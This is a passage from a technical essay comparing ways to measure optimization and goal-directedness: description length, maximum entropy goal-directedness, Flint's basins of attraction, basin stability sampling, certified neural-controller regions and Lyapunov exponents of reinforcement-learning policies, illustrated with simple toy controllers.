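With α = 1, the three outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. The steady agent averages 1.64 bits and the gambler 2.64, so the steady agent leads by 1 bit, the same as its lead in expected utility. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 changes no one's preferences, but the averages become 2.33 and 4.33 bits and the lead doubles to 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are just relabelled units of utility. The original post had already noted that α can be chosen freely, and did not offer the equivalence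 as a way to compare optimizers.

The equivalence does help explain what an agent achieves. The average description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus the KL divergence of their distribution from the target distribution P. In the example, both agents have a divergence of 1.64 bits, and the gambler's average description length is one bit longer because of the entropy of its coin flip. So if an agent cannot reduce entropy, maximizing utility means making the distribution of outcomes as close to P as possible.

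Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this could work for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of paperclips, since a description cannot be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it. For infinite cases, johnswentworth proposed keeping only the differences between description lengths, which stay finite even when the lengths are infinite.

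Matt MacDermott commented that the same expression appears in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who represents preferences as a probability distribution over what an agent expects to observe. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) goes in the opposite direction and defines an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it. This fixes the scale of utility, but it assumes that an agent's predictions reveal what it wants, as when a hungry agent gives a high probability to finding food.

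### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale of utility might be meaningful because real systems don't always take the best action. The scale could represent how large a difference in utility has to be before a system reliably acts on it. One way to set the scale is to fit it to the system's behavior.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified if doing so helps predict its behavior. MEG compares two predictions of an agent's actions, one that assumes the agent has a goal and one that assumes it acts at random.

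For each level of expected utility, the goal-based model uses the most random policy that reaches it, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of competence. In a problem where the agent sees the full state, this policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. If the agent has k possible actions at each step, then

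MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ ln π_β(action | state) − ln(1/k) ]

where π_β is the model policy, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the average is over the agent's actual behavior.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts 80%, and MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged, so MEG avoids the problem with description length. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign in such cases.

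MEG treats the steady agent very differently than the other measures do. If the agent can choose among the three outcomes, it scores only 0.12 bits, while an agent that always picks the best scores 1.58. A system pursuing these utilities would have little reason to pick the middle option every time, so the utilities predict the steady agent's behavior poorly. A utility function that ranked the middle outcome highest would give the steady agent the full 1.58 bits.

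### Computing it for a trained agent

To compute MEG for a known goal, the experimenter picks a starting β and works backward from the last step to find the value of each action. The experimenter then compares the average utility of the resulting model policy with that of the agent, raising β if the agent does better and lowering it if the agent does worse. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as a function of β, so this search cannot get stuck on a lower one. The experimenter can use recorded behavior instead of the agent itself, but still needs to be able to run other policies in the same environment.

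The goal is often unknown. *Math for AI safety* notes that no theory yet predicts from an agent's training which utility function will describe its behavior, and that this function may not be the training reward. The experimenter can instead use a neural network as the utility function and adjust its weights along with β. This search may stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. For optimal policies, MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal generally gives weaker evidence that success was deliberate. With a fitted utility function, MEG stayed between 32 and 36 nats because the agent always headed for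 the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained this behavior better than the true reward did.

In another experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When it did so on a tenth of its steps, MEG was 2.4 nats for the true reward but 26.1 nats for a fitted one. The gap is probably due to the large loss of reward that a random step near a cliff can cause. A few falls lower the agent's average utility, and the model policy that matches this average is much more random than the agent.

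These experiments were small, and the calculation may be intractable in larger environments. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's MEG with respect to its own text would reveal very little. The score also depends on which states the agent visits, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

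### Goal-directed but not powerful

A system with a high MEG score may still be unable to achieve much. For example, suppose one version of controller A has pushes of up to 1 and another has pushes of up to 0.1. Each has eleven pushes to choose from and always picks the single best one for keeping the position near zero, so both get the maximum score of 2.4 nats per step. But the weaker version fails whenever the position starts more than 0.1 from zero, because doubling then moves the position further than its largest push can correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly treats goal-directedness as one of three "pillars" of agency, separate from intelligence and the range of actions open to a system.

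MEG does not separate goal-directedness from skill, however. An agent that tries hard and chooses badly is difficult to tell from one that isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability an agent uses:

goal-directedness = (agent's performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance)

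This is expected utility with a new zero and scale, like the measures Proposition 1 allows, except that the scale depends on the agent's abilities. To estimate those abilities, the researchers tested language models on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to measure blocks with a noisy ruler and build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The researchers recorded the model's errors when it only had to measure, simulated the towers it could have built with errors of that size, and compared them with the towers it did build. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of their own abilities, often because they took too few measurements.

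Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. For example, they argue that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. But MEG is then zero for every policy, which is sensible when the behavior provides no evidence either way. Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or just food, and its behavior in one maze may fit all three equally well. They also point out that two mice reacting to each other don't fit the causal diagrams behind MEG, which model a single agent and allow no loops.

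Looking inside the agent may help with some of this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. The model's moves became less optimal as the mazes grew larger and denser, even with the same instructions, so someone measuring only behavior could mistake a harder maze for a weaker goal. The researchers then trained small networks to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map, which suggests that some of its apparent failures to pursue the goal were errors about where things were.

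## The size of the region that leads to the target

Controller C looks the same as A unless it starts more than 1/4 away from zero. Finding the difference requires considering where the system would have gone from other starting states, and Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* is based on this question.

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, moves from a large basin of attraction to a small set of target states, and keeps moving toward the same targets after a disturbance. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint are an example, because they rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

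One of Flint's main examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)²:

next x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone pauses the program and overwrites x, the program continues from the new value and still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were overwritten this way.

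The program doesn't reach 1.414 from every starting value of x, although Flint says that x can start at any number the computer can represent. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, the other square root of 2. From 100 each step overshoots by more than the last, and x grows without limit. If the target is 1.414 and x starts somewhere between −2 and 2, only half of the starting values are in the basin. This doesn't invalidate the definition, but it is safer to measure the basin than to assume it, even for a program of a few lines.

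Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many dimensions of the system one can disturb, and by how much, before it stops heading for its target. Duality is how clearly the system divides into an optimizer and the thing it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as effective. A robot that moves a vase has high duality, and it is also highly retargetable because changing a few memory registers could make it put the vase somewhere else. Controller B is retargetable too, since adding a constant of 0.25 to its rule turns it into D.

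A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. If a robot is added to make sure the ball gets there, the ball reaches the bottom from the same starting positions, but it can also get past a barrier because the robot lifts it over. Flint therefore regards the ball with the robot as the stronger optimizing system, although an observer who varied only the starting position would see no difference. The robot also adds weaknesses, since cutting a wire could stop it and flipping a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point.

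Flint describes two ways his definition differs from Yudkowsky's approach. It applies to whole systems, which need not contain an agent with preferences, and it depends on whether the system would still reach the target after a disturbance, not on how improbable the result was.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan illustrates why this matters with an example in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A good Go player is winning a game, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they blunder or disappear. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so a measure that compares the outcome with what would happen without the player implies that the player is optimizing to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

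One reviewer of Flint's essay considered the clause about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance just puts the system in another state, and if that state is in the basin, the system returns to the target by definition. This holds for a single disturbance, but repeated ones can drive a system out of its basin before it has time to recover. The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint's definition doesn't require this ability, so it also covers bacteria and runaway global warming.

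### Bottle caps, rocks and trees

Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticized definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. Without its cap, a bottle would lose water through spills and evaporation, so these definitions count the cap as an optimizer of the amount of water in the bottle. Filan's second example is a liver. A person would earn far less without one, but it is odd to say that the liver optimizes their bank balance.

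Flint responds to the first example by saying that the capped bottle has no basin larger than its target. If all the water starts inside, it stays inside, but a molecule placed outside does not return. On the liver example, Flint thinks asking which part of a working person is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

A commenter relayed a colleague's objection that Flint got the desired result for the bottle cap by choosing a convenient basin. If the cap let water molecules in but not out, every water molecule in a sealed room would eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle, so the basin would be the whole room. The example is good, but the objection is weak because once someone chooses the target and the states to consider, the physics determines which states lead to the target. An ordinary cap and a one-way cap have different basins because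 they behave differently. The one-way cap counts as part of an optimizing system, and Flint accepted a similar case, a container that evaporates water and condenses it in the middle.

Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It and an ordinary cap perform equally well unless somebody tries to unscrew them. Filan still prefers a definition based on a system's internal workings, partly because one purpose of a definition is to recognize an optimizer *before* running it. A basin measure can't do that unless somebody has a good enough model to simulate or analyse the system.

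A rock on level ground stays wherever somebody puts it. Each position leads only to itself, so there is no basin to measure. If the same rock lies at the bottom of a hollow, its basin is the whole hollow, even if nobody ever moves it and its relative optimization stays at zero bits.

Some dull systems do well on robustness. Another commenter mentions a metal bar, which returns to an even temperature from almost any pattern of heating, even after losing a small piece. An AI, by contrast, could stop working completely if its computer lost a small piece. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors of this kind are optimizers but calls them "boring" and says the more interesting ones are found among agents.

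A tree's target is any of the many shapes a full-grown tree can have, and its basin includes a seed, a sapling and even a stump that can sprout a new trunk. It has little duality, meaning that it doesn't divide easily into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. The DNA is not clearly a separate optimizer, because every cell has a copy and damage to a few copies makes little difference.

Some agents have to make things worse before making them better. If the ball is stuck in a dip partway down the valley, the robot must first push it uphill. If lower positions rank higher, the ball's relative optimization is negative until it has cleared the rim and rolled below its starting height. The basin measure still counts the robot's work in full, as long as the observer waits for the ball to reach the target.

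But ignoring the route can be too lenient, because a system may pass through a disaster on its way to the target. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), a study of power grids and similar networks, therefore also measured "survivability", the share of trajectories that never leave a desirable region during the simulation.

### Can a closed system have an attractor?

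Flint's optimizing systems are physically closed, but classical mechanics seems to rule out attractors in closed systems. A system's phase space is the set of all its possible mechanical states, each of which gives the position and momentum of every particle. By Liouville's theorem, a region of phase space may change shape over time but its volume stays the same, so a large basin cannot contract into a small target.

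MIT Press' *Liouville's Theorem*, part of a mechanics textbook, goes further and proves that such a system has no attractors if its phase space is bounded. As any small region evolves in equal time steps, its successive images all have the same volume. Because the space is finite, two of these images must overlap. Tracing both back by the same number of steps shows that some later image overlaps the original region. Some states in the region therefore return to it, so the region's states cannot all have entered an attractor permanently. In a perfectly sealed room, a gas that starts in one corner will in theory gather there repeatedly.

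Balls still come to rest in valleys because friction passes their energy to the atoms around them. Those atoms move slightly differently depending on where the ball started. *Liouville's Theorem and the Foundation of Classical Mechanics* gives the example of a block sliding to a stop on a table. Two different starting speeds seem to lead to the same final state only because nobody can measure the differences among the atoms.

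The attractor therefore exists only in a coarse-grained description, in which microscopic states that look alike count as one state. Alternatively, one can treat the atoms as an environment outside the system. The range of the ball's possible positions and velocities then shrinks, and the environment absorbs the entropy.

Either reply changes what "a small set of targets" means. One of Flint's commenters considered a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed container. Growth raises the total entropy, so there are *more* microscopic arrangements with a full-grown mushroom than with spores and fresh soil. The target is small only if the observer counts states more coarsely, such as by the shape of what is growing. This objection succeeds against Flint's definition as written, and anyone measuring a basin has to say which variables they are using.

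How much a region shrinks depends on the variables used to describe it. In the textbook's example, friction slows a weight on a spring. With the textbook's numbers, a region of positions and velocities shrinks to about 0.25% of its original area in ten units of time. The area stays constant if we describe the same motion with a different momentum variable, which grows exponentially as the weight settles.

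Another problem is that any sealed system eventually runs down. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or adding a time limit, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends toward its target up to some time T. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

### Basin stability

In the comments on *The ground of optimization*, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Another commenter pointed out that this measure is easy to inflate. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to zero takes 256 possible states to one. With a 64-bit variable, it takes about 18 billion billion states to one, but the program is no more impressive.

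Instead of comparing the basin with the target, one can compare it with a fixed set of starting states. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, introduced this measure for systems with several possible long-run states, such as power grids and the Amazon rainforest. If B is the basin and Q is a region of starting states with finite volume, then

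basin stability = volume of the part of Q inside B / volume of Q

Basin stability is the probability that a starting state drawn uniformly at random from the set Q leads to the target. It does not account for the target's size, so a target that includes every state has a basin stability of 1. A basin stability value therefore means little without a stated target.

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, replace the even draw with any probability distribution over disturbances. To estimate the result, a researcher draws n starting states from the distribution, runs the system from each until its destination is clear, and counts how many runs reach the target. If p is the true share,

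standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 runs, the standard error of the estimated share of starting points in the basin is at most about 2.2 percentage points. This error does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the researcher does not have to map the basin's shape. A few hundred runs are often enough, far fewer than are needed to estimate a high score in bits. This advantage disappears if the basin contains only a tiny share of the starting points.

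The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero if every run succeeds or every run fails. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* used a standard correction that amounts to adding about two successes and two failures to the data. If all 200 runs succeed, the estimate becomes 99% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

Schultz and colleagues also tested the method on basins with complicated shapes. For a driven pendulum with fractal boundaries between its basins, rounding errors changed the destinations of some individual runs but had no systematic effect on the overall shares. The method did much worse on "riddled" basins, in which every point has points arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. In one such system, changing the arithmetic precision changed the estimates by up to 50%. To check for this problem, they recommend repeating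 the calculation at lower precision and comparing the change in the estimate with the standard error.

Basin stability can contradict measures based on small disturbances. In a simple model by Menck and colleagues, forest cover grows if it is above a critical threshold and dies back to savanna if it is below. With a growth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.2, for example, the forest settles at 80% cover. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 20% to 70%, the share of starting levels that lead to forest falls from 80% to 30%. The forest still recovers from a small loss as quickly as before, so someone who measured only recovery speed would miss the greater risk of dieback to savanna.

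### The controllers, and what their scores depend on

Suppose the target is zero and the starting points are again spread evenly from −1 to 1. Controllers A and B succeed from every starting point except the two endpoints, and C succeeds from a quarter of the starting points. D fails to reach zero, but the basin of its own attractor at 0.5 is as large as A's basin.

The table also shows how many positions are within 1/16 of zero after two and five steps. This count is similar to the finite-time basin stability in *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), which is the share of trajectories that return within a time T.

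| Controller | Near zero after 2 steps | Near zero after 5 steps | Basin for zero | Basin for its own attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| D | 4% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

After two steps, B looks no better than C, although B will eventually succeed from four times as many starts. D's 4% only pass near zero, so an observer has to check that the position *stays* there.

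The scores also depend on the region of starting positions. If it extends from −2 to 2, A and B fall to 50%, because no push can bring back a position more than 1 from zero, and C falls to 12.5%. If it extends only from −1/4 to 1/4, all three score 100%. Weighting the starting positions unevenly has a similar effect. If 90% of disturbances leave the position within 1/4 of zero, C scores at least 90% and looks almost as robust as A.

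Repeated disturbances are harder for a system to recover from than a single one. Suppose A is resting at zero and a push moves its position to 0.9. A returns to zero in four steps, through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A recovers again from a second push of the same size after that. But if the second push comes after only one step, it moves the position from 0.8 to 1.7, and A can never recover.

All of these disturbances change the position. Changing A's rule from −2x to +2x would drive every position except zero away from the target, and no score in the table reflects that weakness.

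### Certified regions for neural-network controllers

Sampling cannot prove that every start in a region succeeds. If a controller fails from 0.1% of starts, a random sample of 1,000 will include no failures more than a third of the time. For safety, engineers would prefer a certified region of attraction, which is a set of states with a proof that the system reaches its target from each of them. The proof normally uses a Lyapunov function, which falls along every trajectory until the system settles.

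In recent work, researchers often train one neural network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function, using sampled states, and then use a solver to check the conditions over the whole region. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allowed for outside disturbances up to a known size. The system may then never settle exactly at the target, so they guarantee that it ends up within a certain distance of the target and stays there. Their solver divides the region into smaller pieces and checks each one using limits on how sharply the networks can curve.

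They tried the method on six systems, including a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six numbers for its position, its tilt and their rates of change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a similar planar drone as a benchmark. In that benchmark, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone replaces the equations of motion, which makes checking easier. The proof then applies to the network, and the real drone may behave differently.

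Controllers are harder to train and check in higher dimensions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that the region of attraction becomes a vanishing fraction of the space around it as dimensions increase. If the region covers half the range of each variable, it fills a quarter of the space with two variables but only about a millionth with twenty. Random training samples would then almost never land inside it, so the paper's method searches for useful samples. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends certified regions beyond the area used in training but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

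Researchers often describe the size of a certified region by comparing it with the region an older method certifies. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), for example, reports much less conservative estimates than traditional Lyapunov methods give. For systems with random noise, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports a larger certified region than an earlier polynomial-based technique gave. These comparisons show progress in certification methods, but they don't measure what share of the plausible disturbances the region covers. Dividing the certified region's volume by the volume of a stated region of starting states would give a lower bound on basin stability.

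The bound may be well below the true value. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certified a controller for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air. A numerical check suggested that the controller works over a larger region than the proof covers. One controller may therefore have a larger certified region than another because of differences in the proofs rather than in the controllers.

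### Disturbing a language-model agent

No one can write down a Lyapunov function for a language model that edits software, but an experimenter can estimate its basin by sampling, with only a target, a set of disturbances and many runs. The target might be a program that passes all its tests. The experimenter could stop the agent partway through, delete a file or undo its last few changes, and let it continue. If the agent still reaches the target in 140 of 200 disturbed runs, its score is 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

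A language model's choices are partly random, so the same disturbance may keep it from reaching the target in some runs but not others. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends basin stability to systems with noise by averaging the probability of success over starting states. One run from each sampled start is enough to estimate this average, and the standard error has the same form as before.

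The experimenter would need to compare a score of 70% with undisturbed runs. If the agent finishes only 72% of those, the disturbances hardly matter and the agent is unreliable at the task. The experimenter should also check what happens if nobody restarts the agent, in case an automatic backup restores the deleted file.

The hardest choice is probably which disturbances to test. Researchers can sample positions on a line evenly, but there is no obvious way to do the same for files, instructions and an agent's own notes. Single-node basin stability, a method from research on power grids, offers a partial solution. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes how researchers using it disturb one part of the grid at a time and leave the rest at its normal operating point. For an agent, separate scores for each part would be more useful than an average. If an agent recovered from 90% of file deletions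 but only 20% of false entries in its notes, nobody could tell from the 55% average which part to protect.

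## How fast errors shrink or grow

Controllers A and B have the same basin of attraction, but A removes a small error in one step, while B only halves it. The Lyapunov exponent, from dynamical systems theory, measures this difference. It is distinct from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to certify basins.

### A quantity that falls along every trajectory

For a pendulum with friction, total energy is a Lyapunov function because it falls along every trajectory until the pendulum comes to rest. The distance from 0 is a Lyapunov function for A and B if they start between −1 and 1. For D, the distance from 0.5 is a Lyapunov function.

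A Lyapunov function also orders a system's states. If lower values rank higher, the system never moves to a lower-ranked state, so its relative optimization in Altair's sense is never negative. This alone does not show that every system with a Lyapunov function is an optimizer.

A theorem by Charles Conley shows why that would include far too much. It covers every flow (a system that changes continuously by a fixed rule) on a compact space (here, a closed and bounded set of states). Conley separated the recurrent states from the rest. A state is recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges are required to be. Resting points, cycles and chaotic attractors all belong to the recurrent part. Conley proved that some function of the state falls along every trajectory outside the recurrent part and stays constant on each separate piece inside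 it.

The theorem doesn't require an agent or a goal, so a cooling cup of coffee also has such a function. In a system without friction, every state may be recurrent, in which case the function is constant everywhere and doesn't rank the states.

The doubling position illustrates the same point without the theorem. If nobody pushes, the position moves away from its target and 1/|x| halves at every step, so the position improves under an ordering that ranks farther as better. This is again the problem of choosing a goal after the fact.

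A Lyapunov function also has no fixed scale. If a positive function V falls along every trajectory, so does V³, so the size of the fall doesn't measure speed. Conley's function is constant inside a chaotic attractor, and a walking robot may spend nearly all its time in one. A Lyapunov exponent can still describe how fast errors shrink or grow there.

### The rate at which nearby states separate

Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the distance between them grows:

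λ₁ = lim (t → ∞) lim (ŝ₀ → s₀) (1/t) ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

Here sₜ and ŝₜ are the states of the two copies after t steps. The natural logarithm gives nats per step, and base 2 gives bits per step. At a rate of +1 bit per step, an error doubles each step, and at −1 bit per step it halves.

The order of the limits matters because two copies of a bounded system can only get so far apart. If the starting distance were fixed, the copies would eventually stop separating and the average growth rate would fall to zero. Taking the starting distance to zero first keeps the copies close together for as long as the measurement lasts.

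A system with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents. A tiny ball of starting states deforms into an ellipsoid over time, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of its axes. The sum of the exponents is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume, which connects the exponents to entropy. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) classifies systems by the signs of the largest exponent and the sum.

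| Largest exponent | Sum | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories come together |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate and the volume between them grows |

As the middle row shows, nearby points can move apart even while the total area shrinks. Suppose a baker stretches a square of compressible dough to twice its length, squeezes it to a quarter of its width, cuts it in half and lays the halves side by side within the original square. Specks that were close together are now twice as far apart along the length, but the dough covers half the area it did. The exponents are +1 bit for the length and −2 bits for the width, and their sum is −1 bit, which matches the halving of the area.

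A largest exponent of zero means that errors neither grow nor shrink exponentially. For example, if a puck on frictionless ice starts slightly too fast, the error in its position grows only in proportion to time. The puck never gets back to where it should have been, but Young and Pugeault still class an exponent of zero as stable.

The usual method of estimating the exponents comes from the physicist Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues. With Young and Pugeault's settings, it works as follows.

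1. Choose a starting state and make N copies of the system, each displaced by 0.0001 along a different state variable.
2. Run the original and the copies for ten steps.
3. Measure how far the first copy now is from the original, divide by 0.0001, and record the logarithm.
4. Take the second copy's displacement, remove whatever part of it points along the first, and record the growth of the remainder in the same way. For each later copy, remove the parts along all the earlier directions.
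5. Rescale every remaining displacement to 0.0001, place the copies at those distances from the original's current state, and return to step 2.
6. After 1,000 steps, add up the logarithms for each copy and divide by 1,000.

The rescaling keeps the errors small. Without step 4, almost every displacement would soon point in the direction of fastest growth, and the method would give the largest exponent N times. Young and Pugeault repeated the calculation with fewer rounds and starting states, and found that their estimates had settled by 100 rounds and 20 starting states.

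### The four controllers

The doubling system has only one state variable, so its largest exponent equals the sum of its exponents. At the point where a controller settles, the exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which one step multiplies a small error.

| Controller | Settles at | A small error after one step | Exponent, bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Gone | −∞ |
| B | 0 | Half as large | −1 |
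| C | 0 | Gone | −∞ |
| D | 0.5 | Half as large | −1 |
| No push | Nowhere | Twice as large | +1 |

An exponent of minus infinity is valid, but a single such value makes any average that includes it infinite. It also makes Benettin's method fail at step 5, because there is no displacement left to rescale.

The exponent distinguishes A from B. But it is the same for C as for A, although C fails from three quarters of the starting states, and the same for D as for B, although D settles in the wrong place. An exponent at an attractor doesn't depend on how many starting states lead there or on whether anyone wanted the system to go there.

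The exponent also depends on when the measurement begins. Starting from 0.9, A pushes as hard as it can for the first three steps. A copy that started slightly farther out would get the same pushes, so the gap between the two would double each step. Over those three steps A's exponent is +1 bit per step, the same as with no controller. On the fourth step both land on zero.

### Good walkers with positive exponents

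Young and Pugeault used Benettin's method on policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They used seven simulated physics tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target. In Cartpole Balance, it keeps a pole upright on a cart, and in Cartpole Swingup, it must first swing the pole up. These three tasks have four state variables each. The other four have 18 each, and in them the agent makes a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, or makes a simulated cheetah run.

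The researchers trained three algorithms on each task, with three random seeds for each. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from stored experience how valuable each action is. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. For comparison, a fourth controller did nothing. The state was the simulator's full list of positions, angles and velocities, and the distance was the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. (The list mixes meters with radians, but this makes no difference in the long run, because a constant factor disappears from the average.)

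The do-nothing controller had a largest exponent of 0 on every task. On the three simple tasks, the largest exponent was negative for SAC and TD3, so small errors died out, and slightly positive for Dreamer V3. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos, with a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents.

These policies performed well. On Walker Walk, Dreamer V3 averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000, and its largest exponent was 0.16 nats per step. At that rate, an error doubles about every four steps, and an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in under 60 steps. Young and Pugeault also tilted the torso of a SAC walker by 0.0005 degrees, and after 50 steps its movements were clearly different.

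A lower exponent doesn't necessarily mean stronger optimization. An agent that lies on the floor has a lower exponent than one that walks, because a walker has no single state to return to. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), a later paper on the same problem, points out that the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Many sequences of leg movements earn the same reward, so a humanoid that stumbles slightly gains nothing by getting back in step with a copy that didn't. A cart balancing a pole does have a best state, and a policy that returns to it also removes errors.

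If the policy ignores how far along the track the walker is, the largest exponent cannot be negative, even for a perfectly regular gait. A walker that starts a millimeter ahead of its copy will stay a millimeter ahead. This explains an exponent of zero, but not the positive exponent that indicates chaos. Walking allows chaos but does not require it, and Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on Cartpole Balance, where it kept moving around within a region of high reward.

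Young and Pugeault also measured the exponent of the reward. Since the reward at each step is a single number, it has only one exponent. This exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, so the errors that grew in Dreamer's states had little effect on its reward. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponent was positive. Some of this may be harmless, since two walkers that are out of step could earn different rewards at each moment but the same total. But when the researchers varied the size of a single small initial push to a SAC walker, its total reward also rose and fell erratically, and some pushes led to much worse runs than the average would suggest.

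### Training policies to have smaller exponents

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Dreamer's model makes random predictions, so repeated runs from the same state can give different futures. The modified version generates three and penalizes the policy for the variance among them, both in the predicted states and in the model's internal state.

The table compares ordinary Dreamer V3 with the penalized version. The last column compares their rewards in a separate test, in which the researchers added random noise to every observation.

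| Task | Reward | Largest exponent | Better with noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | Not reported |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | Yes |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | Yes |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | About the same |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | Yes |
| Walker Run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | Yes |
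| Cheetah Run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | About the same |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only on Pointmass. These results mostly support Young and Pugeault's conclusion that the penalty makes policies more stable, but not their conclusion that the policies are therefore more robust to noise. The exponent fell by far the most on Walker Stand, where policies got no better at coping with noise, while on Cartpole Swingup they got better although the exponent rose. With only three seeds per task, some of the differences may be chance. The penalty may also help with noise in some way that the exponent doesn't measure.

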